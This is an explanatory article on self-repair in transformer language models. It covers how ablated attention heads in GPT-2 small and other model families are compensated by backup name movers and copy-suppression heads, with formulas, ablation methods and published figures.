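# Self-repair and backup heads in language models: how ablated attention heads are compensated, and what this means for comparing model families

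## Attention heads, ablation and the definition of self-repair

Self-repair occurs when researchers disable one component of a language model and other components change their output, so that the prediction suffers less than the loss of that component would suggest. It matters mostly to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the individual parts of a trained network do. Researchers in this field usually test a part's importance by disabling it and measuring how much worse the model gets, so self-repair can make an important part appear to do almost nothing. The first known case came from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, where "backup name movers" compensate for disabled attention heads. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in a much larger model from Google DeepMind, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda,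 2024) found it for single heads on ordinary text in several kinds of model.

### The residual stream and the logits

All of these models are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B), and a stack of layers then adds to that vector. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part consists of many heads working in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. The MLP works on each position separately and passes its vector through several thousand units called neurons.

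The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write one layer as two additions:

$$x'_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x'_i + \mathrm{MLP}_i(x'_i)$$

No component overwrites the stream. Each one reads it and adds an output, so a later component can cancel an earlier one only by adding a vector that points the opposite way. It follows that the vector at the end of the last layer is a plain sum, $r = \sum_i C_i$, with one term $C_i$ for the original token embedding, one for every head and one for every MLP layer. (One can go further and split an MLP layer's term into its neurons.)

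Two more steps turn this sum into a prediction. A normalization step first rescales it. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a simpler version in Llama and Chinchilla, skips the subtraction and divides by

$$\sigma(r) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{j=1}^{d} r_j^2}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector. Then the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, converts the rescaled vector into logits, one score per candidate next token. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

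Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a raw logit can change when the prediction does not. Both McGrath's team and Rushing and Nanda therefore shift the logits to average zero before comparing two runs. Taking the difference between two logits also avoids the problem, because any shared constant cancels. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct continuation is "Mary", Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, score a model by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

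### Direct effect and total effect

Because the final vector is a sum, one would like to split the right token's logit into a share for each component. Normalization gets in the way, since the divisor depends on the whole sum. The standard remedy is to hold the divisor at the value it had in the intact run. The logits are then linear in the component outputs, and the right token's logit is, up to a constant, the sum of one term per component:

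$$\mathrm{DE}_i = w \cdot C_i$$

Here $w$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the correct token's logit, with the fixed normalization included. Rushing and Nanda call this term the direct effect of component $i$. A head has a large positive direct effect if its output points along $w$, and it lowers the correct token's logit if its output points against $w$.

A head can also help indirectly, by writing information that later heads and MLP layers use. The direct effect does not include this contribution. A component that writes at an earlier position has no direct effect on the final prediction, because only an attention head can carry its output to the last position.

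McGrath and colleagues put the distinction in the language of causal inference. Let $Y$ be the logit, and suppose that an experimenter changes a component's output from $z$ to $z'$. For the total effect, everything after the component recomputes freely:

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(\text{set } z') - Y(\text{intact})$$

For the direct effect, the experimenter makes the same change but also resets every other component to its output $m$ from the intact run, so that none of them can respond:

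$$\mathrm{DE\ of\ the\ change} = Y(\text{set } z', \text{ hold all others at } m) - Y(\text{intact})$$

McGrath and colleagues found that, in most layers and on most prompts, ablating a head with a positive direct effect lowered the logit by less than that effect. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, because ablation removes the head's own contribution to the logit. If no later component reads the head's output and the divisor stays fixed, the logit falls by exactly that contribution. If later components do read it, they lose an input that training fitted them to use, so one would expect them to do worse and the logit to fall further.

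This expectation is not guaranteed to hold, because it assumes that later components support the right answer and depend on the removed head to do so. A later component may instead lower the answer's logit in proportion to the head's output, so removing the head also removes some of that suppression. Or a later component may contribute more when the head's output is missing.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

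To ablate a component is to replace its output during a run. The choice of replacement affects what one measures.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros, so the head's direct effect becomes exactly zero. But if the head adds roughly the same vector on every text, zero ablation removes that constant part too, and the later layers have never operated without it. Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation can considerably change the size of the residual stream, and with it the divisor in the final normalization, so they advise against it.

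Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a batch of text. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes only the part specific to the current text.

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the output the same head gave on some other text. The replacement is a vector the head really produces, but the result depends on which text is chosen, because a single replacement may by chance favour or harm the right token. McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation and saw large variation between them, though the direct effect of the ablated layer was near zero on average.

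With all three replacements, the other components still process the original text, so the combination of their outputs with the replacement may be one that no input could produce. Rushing and Nanda caution that some apparent compensation could be an artifact of this mismatch.

### The formula

Self-repair is the gap between the two effects. Rushing and Nanda define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

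where each $\Delta$ is the value after ablation minus the value before. In their example a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the right token. Someone ablates it, and the logit falls by only 0.2. The head's own direct effect has gone from 0.5 to about zero, a change of −0.5, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Changes elsewhere in the model have made up for 0.3 of the 0.5 logits lost.

Under resample ablation, this estimate of repair is approximate because the replacement output can have a direct effect of its own. If replacing the head's output reduced its direct effect from 0.5 to 0.1, the head would have lost only 0.4, and the same fall of 0.2 in the model's output would mean a repair of 0.2.

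The formula can also give a negative number, which can mean two different things. The first row below is the published example. The other rows apply the same formula to invented figures, with a replacement whose direct effect is zero.

| Head's direct effect before ablation | Change in the logit | Self-repair by the formula | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
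| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the model does better without the head |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial repair of a head that was lowering the logit |

In the last row, the head had been lowering the right answer's logit. Removing it should have raised the logit by 0.5, but the rest of the model offset 0.3 of that rise. This is ordinary compensation with the sign reversed. In the row above, the head had been raising the logit, and removing it lowered the logit by more than the head's own contribution because later components that relied on the head performed worse. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair. Both rows give −0.3, so readers need to know the sign of the head's original direct effect to interpret the figure.

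Repair and breakage can also occur in the same run and offset each other, so a total of zero is weak evidence that nothing changed. For example, if some later components add 0.4 to the logit and others reduce it by 0.3, the formula gives 0.1, which makes the model's reaction look much smaller than it was.

Direct effects are computed with the divisor held fixed, but in the ablated run the real divisor usually changes, which rescales the whole logit. Although this change can't be attributed to any head or MLP layer, it is part of the difference between the two terms and therefore counts as self-repair.

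Gupta and colleagues use different names for the same subtraction. They call the lost contribution of the ablated heads the "deficit" $D$ and the fall in the output score the "harm" $H$, so repair is $D - H$. The three research teams differ more in what they ablate and measure than in notation, so a repair of 0.3 logits in one study is not equivalent to 0.3 in another. McGrath's team ablated whole attention layers on prompts about facts and followed the logit of the model's own top prediction. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time on general text and followed the logit of the token that actually came next. Gupta's team ablated groups of heads on sentences like the one about Mary and John and followed the logit difference.

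All of these measures also measure the repair of direct effects. A head that only prepares information for later heads has little direct effect to lose, so the formula reveals little about whether anything replaces its work. Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their study.

### Five model families and where their designs differ

Most of the evidence comes from five families, each a group of models with the same developer, architecture and training recipe. Two design choices are directly relevant to self-repair.

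Dropout was an early suspected cause of self-repair. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes it as the random removal of a certain percentage of features in each training pass, which is similar to ablation. Training with parts missing at random can encourage a network to distribute computation so that no single part is indispensable.

The other choice is the order of attention and MLP within a layer. In the equations above they run in sequence, and the MLP reads a stream to which the heads of its own layer have already added their output. In a parallel layer both read the same input:

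$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(x_i) + \mathrm{MLP}_i(x_i)$$

The MLP in a parallel layer cannot respond to the ablation of a head in the same layer, because it never receives the head's output. If that layer is the last one, only the final normalization remains downstream. In a sequential model, the last layer's MLP can still compensate. The two designs therefore differ in how they can respond to the ablation of a last-layer head, regardless of training.

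| Family | Developer | Sizes (parameters) | Dropout in training | Attention and MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 124 million to 1.5 billion | 0.1 | In sequence |
| OPT | Meta AI | 125 million to 175 billion | 0.1, none on embeddings | In sequence |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 70 million to 12 billion | None | In parallel |
| Llama | Meta AI | 7 to 65 billion in the first release | None reported | In sequence |
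| Chinchilla | Google DeepMind | 7 billion in the self-repair study | None | In sequence |

Some entries are firmer than others. The GPT-2 rate comes from Liu and colleagues' survey of earlier models. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) state the dropout rate directly and say that their design largely follows GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) list dropout rates of zero and use the parallel layout at every size, although the common advice was to avoid it in models below 6 billion parameters. They expected this to hurt their small models but found that these matched OPT models of the same size.

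The Llama entry is partly inferred from an omission. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists its optimizer settings and changes to the original transformer, and includes neither dropout nor a parallel layout among them. For Llama 3, Patrawala and colleagues give equations for a sequential layout. McGrath and colleagues state that their Chinchilla model had no dropout of any kind and that its MLP layers follow its attention layers, although one of their equations, as printed, gives both the same input.

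Their result shows that self-repair does not need dropout. Whether dropout makes it stronger is harder to tell, because the families differ in several ways at once. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in both dropout and layout, and no family in the table combines dropout with parallel layers. Comparing Llama with Pythia comes closer to testing layout alone, but they also differ in training data and normalization. Dropout may well affect how layers interact in the intact model too. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven families, including Llama 3, but not in GPT-2, and they tentatively suggest dropout as the reason. The best models for testing dropout's effect may be the Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters that Liu and colleagues trained with and without it, though they were studying language ability, not ablation.

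All Pythia models saw the same data in the same order, so researchers can compare model sizes with most other things equal. Gupta and colleagues removed heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits to the output score in Pythia models of different sizes. The score rose by about 0.05 logits in the model with 410 million parameters and fell by about 0.38 in the one with 12 billion.

If self-repair varies this much within one family, finding it in GPT-2 or Chinchilla does not justify assuming it elsewhere, and researchers need to measure whether it occurs in other families. Self-repair also complicates studies that compare families by ablation. Suppose a researcher finds a mechanism in GPT-2, ablates the corresponding heads in a Llama model and sees the output hardly change. The Llama model may lack the mechanism, or it may equally have and use it, with the rest of the model compensating for the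 ablated heads.

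## Name mover heads and their backups in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the first backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name mover heads. They had already identified three, which copy the right name to the output when GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. When they ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

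### The task and how to trace it

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is Mary, the indirect object, and the wrong one is John, the subject, whose name appears twice. They generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name's probability averaged 49%.

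"Interpretability in the Wild" used mean ablation, with the average taken over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. No name repeats, so no sentence has a single obvious answer. The average therefore keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about which name is which and which one occurs twice.

The researchers introduced path patching to find the heads that affect the logits directly. They run the model on the original sentence and on the version with unrelated names, then insert one head's output from the second run into the first while holding every other head at its original output. Any change in the logit difference then comes from that head without passing through another head. This is close to the direct effect defined earlier, but it also includes the MLP layers' response to the head's output, because those layers are recomputed.

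### The circuit of 26 heads

A simple procedure solves the task: list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and researchers number both from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. (The abstract in the conference listing of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads, but the full paper lists 26.)

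| Role | Heads | Where they attend | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | From "went" to the first "John" | Mark "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name repeats, and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
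| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the last word to the second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the last word to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies | Contribute more once the name movers are gone |

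The early heads detect that "John" is repeated. Duplicate token heads do this directly by attending from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads rely on the previous token heads, which record at "went" that the word before it was "John". The induction heads use this record to find the word that followed the first "John". The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry the result to the last word of the sentence, where the model predicts a name. There they alter the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends.

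Wang and colleagues tested this step by inserting S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences. When these outputs carried both the wrong name and the wrong position, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" now had the higher logit, by almost as much as "Mary" had before. The wrong position had more than twice the effect of the wrong name.

The name movers attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers attend in the same way but lower the name's logit, a behaviour later named copy suppression.

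### How the backups came to light

After ablating the three name movers, Wang and colleagues repeated path patching on the remaining model. Heads that had made small positive contributions became the main contributors. The negative name movers lowered the logit difference less than before, and head 10.7 even raised it. The researchers excluded heads that already had a role and kept the eight others whose positive effect exceeded 2%. They call this choice arbitrary, but report that a different selection would not change the circuit's behaviour much.

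Four of these eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, while 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and raises the logit of the wrong answer. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". The paper's main text describes it as copying that name, but the appendix describes it as writing negatively.

A head's behaviour in the intact model is also a poor guide to its importance afterwards. Wang and colleagues removed heads one after another from the isolated circuit, with everything outside it ablated. Without the name movers the circuit's logit difference was 2.11, and removing six of the backups as well reduced it to 0.81. The largest single drop, 0.42, came from 11.2, the head that had favoured "John". (The order of removal affects these figures, so they don't rank the heads reliably.)

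### The completeness test

The backups revealed a weakness in the usual test of a circuit, which Wang and colleagues call faithfulness. Researchers ablate every head outside the circuit and compare the result with the whole model. If $F(M)$ is the model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ is the circuit's, then $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. For the 26-head circuit, the difference is 0.46, so the circuit retains 87% of the model's score. But a smaller circuit without the backups and the negative name movers comes within 0.1 of the model, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to include the backups.

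Wang and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to do the task. Each is faithful by itself, so a researcher who finds one has no reason to look for the other. Their remedy is a completeness test. For every subset $K$ of the circuit's heads, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that the heads in $K$ are missing as well. In other words, the circuit and the model have to remain similar when both suffer the same damage. Suppose $K$ is the set of three name movers. The model loses 5% of its score, but a circuit without backups has lost the heads that write the name and does much worse, which reveals that something is missing.

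A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built by a greedy search that added one head at a time to maximize the score. The full circuit did well on random subsets and whole classes, but the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mix heads with several roles (one contains 9.6 and 9.9 together with 2.2, 5.5 and 5.8), and Wang and colleagues could not tell from them what the circuit lacks. Heads outside the 26 probably compensate too.

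### Measuring the hand-off

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a method for finding backups on these heads and measured how much of the name movers' work the backups take over. They used zero ablation, a single sentence template and four samples of 96 prompts. Ablating the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. This 11% fall is about twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported, but the results don't conflict because the two studies used different sentences and different kinds of ablation.

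They then added up each group of heads' direct contributions to the logit difference. In the table below, the row for the rest of the model and the column of changes follow from their figures by subtraction.

| Part of the model | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
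| Rest of the model | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers' direct contribution is almost as large as the whole logit difference, yet removing them lowers that difference by only 0.28. By the formula for self-repair, changes elsewhere made up for 2.24 of the 2.52 lost, or 89%. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the backups, whose contribution roughly tripled, but by their own figures the backups supplied only about half of the compensation. The rest came from the other 133 heads, including the negative name movers, whose combined contribution changed from negative to positive.

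These contributions use each run's own normalization divisor, so part of each change may come from the divisor rather than the heads.

The backups respond gradually as the name movers are weakened or removed, rather than all at once. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers one at a time and measured how much performance dropped on average when they then ablated a backup as well. The drop rose from 0.046 with all the name movers present to 0.102 with none, while for random heads it stayed near 0.01. Halving the name movers' output increased the size of the backups' output by about half as much as removing it entirely did.

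Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate ablations did in total. If the heads contributed independently, the ratio would be 1. We would expect a higher ratio if the heads partly compensate for each other, because removing some of them does little damage while the others remain.

The model shows no comparable self-repair when the circuit's earlier heads are ablated. Ablating the four S-inhibition heads caused a drop of 1.31, more than four times the drop from ablating the name movers, and ablating the induction heads caused a drop of 1.34.

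### Why freezing is stronger evidence than a rise

A rise from 0.57 to 1.68 does not by itself show that the backups cause the repair. Part of the rise could come from a change in the divisor. Even if the backups do write more, later heads may subtract more in response, so the logit difference might have been just as high without the backups' increase.

Gong and colleagues tested this directly by ablating the name movers while freezing the backups' outputs at the last word to their values from the intact run. The backups still contributed their usual amount but could not respond to the ablation, while all other heads and layers could. The logit difference fell to about 1.72, which is 0.57 lower than with ablation alone. The two ablated runs differ only in whether the backups could respond, so the backups' response must account for that 0.57.

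Ablating the backups would not have isolated this effect, because it would also have removed what they contribute when no heads are ablated. That contribution is coincidentally also 0.57.

Freezing the backups caused a drop of only about half the 1.11 increase in their contribution. Gong and colleagues caution that the method does not divide the total repair into shares. When the backups cannot respond, components after them may respond differently. For example, the negative name mover 11.10 comes after most of the backups and may subtract less if they write less.

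Comparisons with other heads make the result less impressive. Freezing eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27, but the standard deviation across the four samples was 0.37, so some random sets may have mattered as much as the backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based importance score, none of them on Wang and colleagues' list, caused a loss of 1.36. The backups contribute to the repair, but they are probably not the most important part of it.

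### Is a backup a distinct kind of head?

The backup heads are already active in the intact model, where they attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Head 10.6 has a weight of 0.29 but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. Its contribution rises to 0.21 after the ablation. Most of the backups are also active on repeated sequences of random tokens, where Wang and colleagues found that the majority of the name movers and backups raised the logit of the correct next token.

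Rushing and Nanda saw the backups move names on ordinary text too, without any ablation. On the IOI sentences, they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to move names. This suggests that the two groups have much the same ability but receive different inputs. Something in the stream changes before it reaches the backups and keeps them from moving the name.

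The experiment doesn't show what that something is. As Rushing and Nanda point out, giving a head an earlier version of the residual stream is the same as zero-ablating every head and MLP layer in between, of which the name movers are only a few. They give no figures for either observation.

Gong and colleagues provide separate evidence that the difference is one of degree. They selected heads in the intact model that attend to the right name and whose weights copy names, then ranked them by direct contribution. The top three were the three name movers. After they excluded heads too close to these three, five weak contributors remained. Three were known backups, and two, 11.1 and 11.6, were new. Freezing these five after the ablation caused a drop of 0.51, compared with 0.13 for similar heads, so a search without ablation had found heads that take part in the repair.

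This description fits at most six of the eight original backups. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before 10.0. All heads in a layer receive the same input, so ablating the name movers cannot change the input or output of 9.0 and 9.7. It can change their measured effect only through later MLP layers or the final normalization. Because the input is the same, it also cannot explain why 9.0 and 9.7 contribute less than 9.6 and 9.9 in the intact model.

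"Backup" is therefore better understood as a head's behavior on one task after a particular ablation than as a type of head. Ablating other heads, or choosing a threshold other than 2%, would produce a different list of backup heads. Even the name movers may not have exact counterparts in a larger model of the same family. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small number of heads that directly affect the answer, but some attended to neither name.

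## Copy suppression: repair by heads that stop subtracting

About half of the compensation that Gong and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small came from heads outside the eight backups, including the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) worked out what head 10.7, which it calls L10H7, does on ordinary text. This explained why both heads lower the correct name's logit, and why they lower it less when the name movers are ablated.

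### What L10H7 does

The text "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". Words that have appeared once often appear again, and the earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" a second time. At the word "and", head L10H7 computes a query vector from the residual stream and attends most to the earlier position whose key vector best matches it. Since the stream at "and" already contains a prediction of "love", the best match is the earlier "love". The head then writes a vector that lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

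McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. To see how much of the head's work it covers, they used OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data, and sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head helped most. These account for half of its total benefit. They counted a prediction as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- A token from earlier in the text was among the ten most likely predictions at the head's input.
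- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

80% of the sample qualified. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", for example, the earlier layers predict "Adobe" again, but the right continuation is "passwords". (The researchers read these intermediate predictions with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model.)

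### Evidence from the weights

A head's weights fall into two parts. The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head attends, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what it writes when it attends there. Researchers can turn each circuit into a table with a row and a column for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, so they can check the head's behaviour on every token without choosing any text.

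The OV table is

$$W_U \, W_{OV} \, E$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $E$ holds a vector for each token, taken from the output of the first MLP layer. Each column lists the logits that the head would add if it attended only to one token. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, a token's own entry should be among the lowest in its column. It was among the ten lowest for 84.70% of tokens and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, where the head gave a word more than 10% of its attention, that word was among the ten most suppressed tokens in 78.24% of cases. Sometimes a close relative came first, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

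In the QK table, $W_U \, W_{QK} \, E$, each query is the direction in the residual stream that raises one token's logit, and the keys are the vectors in $E$. For 95.72% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own. Because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, this result could also arise if L10H7 simply matched similar vectors, whether or not the model was predicting anything. To check, McDougall and colleagues used vectors from $E$ as the queries too. The match was much weaker, with a median rank near 80 instead of 1 for a token's own key. The head therefore matches a predicted token to its earlier occurrence far better than it matches a token to itself.

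In practice, the head's inputs are never as clean as the vectors in these tables. On predictions where L10H7 was most useful, the researchers kept only the part of its key inputs that lies along $E$. Its attention to the words it had favoured, which averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. Keeping only the part of the query that lies along the predicted token's direction also removed much of the attention in many cases.

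### What the 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. A head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each word it attends to. They kept the vectors only for the 5% of words in the text that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of these vectors they kept only the part that lowered that word's own logit. They replaced the other words' vectors with averages.

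They measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's original probabilities $p_i$ with the new ones $q_i$ and is zero when they are identical:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{head mean-ablated}}}$$

with both divergences averaged over OpenWebText. The result was 76.9%. In other words, keeping only copy suppression changed the model's predictions by 23.1% as much as ablating the head's direct effect did. For the 1% of predictions that the ablation changed most, the share rose to 88.1%.

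The share of L10H7's effect that copy suppression explains depends on the measure. Measured by average loss, the training penalty for wrong predictions, the share is 82%. But L10H7 worsens predictions almost as often as it improves them, so gains and losses cancel in that average. Counting the size of each change regardless of its sign reduces the share to 45%. Several other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% on the KL version of the test, although L10H7 scored highest.

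The test is also easier on the QK circuit than on the OV circuit, because it keeps the head's real attention weights for the strongly predicted words, whatever produced them. Restricting attention alone in this way preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting the output alone preserved 81.1%. When the researchers recalculated the attention using only the predicted token's direction, they recovered 25%. Adding related words and a fitted correction for every token raised this to 61%. Most of the worst failures involved capitalized words, so the researchers concluded that the method was probably missing cases of copy suppression rather than revealing a different function. Still, the 76.9% is better evidence about what L10H7 writes than about why it attends where it does.

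### Why suppression improves calibration

A model is well calibrated if the tokens it gives an 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Training penalizes overconfidence because the loss is the negative logarithm of the right token's probability. Raising that probability from 0.98 to 0.99 reduces the loss by only 0.01. But if the confident prediction is wrong, and the extra confidence halves the right token's probability from 0.02 to 0.01, the loss rises by 0.69. A head that lowers confident predictions of repeated words can therefore reduce the average loss, even though some of those predictions are right.

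McDougall and colleagues compared the model's final probabilities with and without each head's output. Most heads concentrated probability on fewer tokens and made the model more overconfident. L10H7 did the opposite, more strongly than any other head. (One sentence in the paper states that removing L10H7 makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this and is probably a slip.)

The researchers caution that better calibration may not be why such heads form. The heads might instead develop to correct earlier layers that copy too readily, or because a shared embedding matrix makes each token tend to predict itself. The second explanation would not account for the weaker copy suppression they also found in Pythia, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

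Training checkpoints partly support the copying explanation. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences like the one about Mary and John in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three models preferred "John", the repeated name. In the smallest model, at step 2,000 of 143,000, a group of heads was already copying "John", while the head that later suppresses it gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention. By step 3,000, that share had risen to 85%. Inserting that head's final weights into the step-2,000 model changed the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85. Suppression developed after copying and corrected an error that copying had caused, but Dahiya and Blondin leave open why they develop in this order.

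### How suppression becomes repair

In the sentence about Mary and John, L10H7 and L11H10 attend to "Mary" and subtract part of what the name movers added to her name's logit. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the two negative heads attend to her name less and subtract less. Because of this release, the logit difference falls by less than the name movers had contributed, even though neither negative head has taken over the copying.

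McDougall and colleagues checked that the name movers control this attention. They replaced only the name movers' signal to the negative heads, using the signal from a sentence with unrelated names. L10H7 then gave "Mary" only 0.08 more attention than the first "John", and for L11H10 the gap was 0.0006.

To divide the repair among components, let $x_c$ be a component's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation and $y_c$ its contribution afterwards. The component's share is

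$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i \in C} (y_i - x_i)}$$

where $C$ contains every component downstream of the name movers. Here is an example with invented figures.

| Component | Before ($x$) | After ($y$) | Change | Share of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | −1.8 | −0.8 | +1.0 | 50% |
| Backup head | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 | 40% |
| Other heads | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 20% |
| MLP layers | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −10% |
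| Total | −1.2 | 0.8 | +2.0 | 100% |

The negative head supplies half of the repair even though it still works against the right answer. The MLP layers have a negative share because their change made the damage worse. These percentages don't measure how complete the repair is. If the ablated heads had contributed 2.5 logits, the changes together would have made up for 80% of the loss, and the negative head alone for 40%.

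In the actual model, L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of the repair. McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of this to copy suppression, because the name movers control where the two heads attend. The result is compatible with Gong and colleagues' figures.

The 39% figure is copy suppression's share of self-repair on one task in one model after one ablation, not a general estimate. It is also slightly unclear which heads were ablated. The paper's text describes removing all three name movers, but the caption of the relevant plot mentions only those in layer 9. The third, L10H0, appears on the plot among the heads that respond. If it was left intact, any increase in its output counts as repair and changes the other heads' shares.

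The suppressors' share of the repair also changes with the number of heads ablated. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, Gupta and colleagues identified copy suppression heads that together lowered the logit difference by 0.41. After they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, this suppression fell by 0.32, while the other heads and the MLP layers added 0.51 to the logit difference. The suppressors' share, leaving out normalization, was again 39%, probably by coincidence. With twenty or more heads ablated, their share was at most a third.

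When one negative head, L10H7, lowers a token's logit, the other, L11H10, has less to suppress, so L11H10 suppresses more if L10H7 is missing. This is self-repair of a head that lowers the logit. It also makes the heads' joint share more informative than their separate shares, because when L10H7 subtracts less after the name movers are removed, L11H10 has more to subtract.

### How name movers steer later heads

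Some of the remaining repair comes from the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues found that when the name movers copy a name, their output makes negative heads attend to it more, which lowers its logit, and makes backup heads, which would raise its logit, attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore weakens the suppression and leads the backups to copy the name more.

This pattern is visible in the weights. The researchers combined each name mover's OV circuit with the QK circuit of each later head to calculate how strongly the later head would attend to each of 141 names after the name mover had copied one of them. They then ranked the copied name by the attention it would attract, from 1 (most) to 141 (least). For L10H7 and L11H10, its median rank was 1 with every earlier name mover. Among the backup heads, the median was 141 for L11H2, 136 to 139 for L10H2 and L10H10, and 114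 to 134 for L10H6. Two other backups, L10H1 and L11H9, showed the effect less consistently, with medians from 39 to 128.

These results suggest why the backups in Rushing and Nanda's experiment began to move names when given an earlier residual stream. That stream does not yet contain the name movers' output. It also lacks much else, but the weights give a specific reason to think the name movers' output matters.

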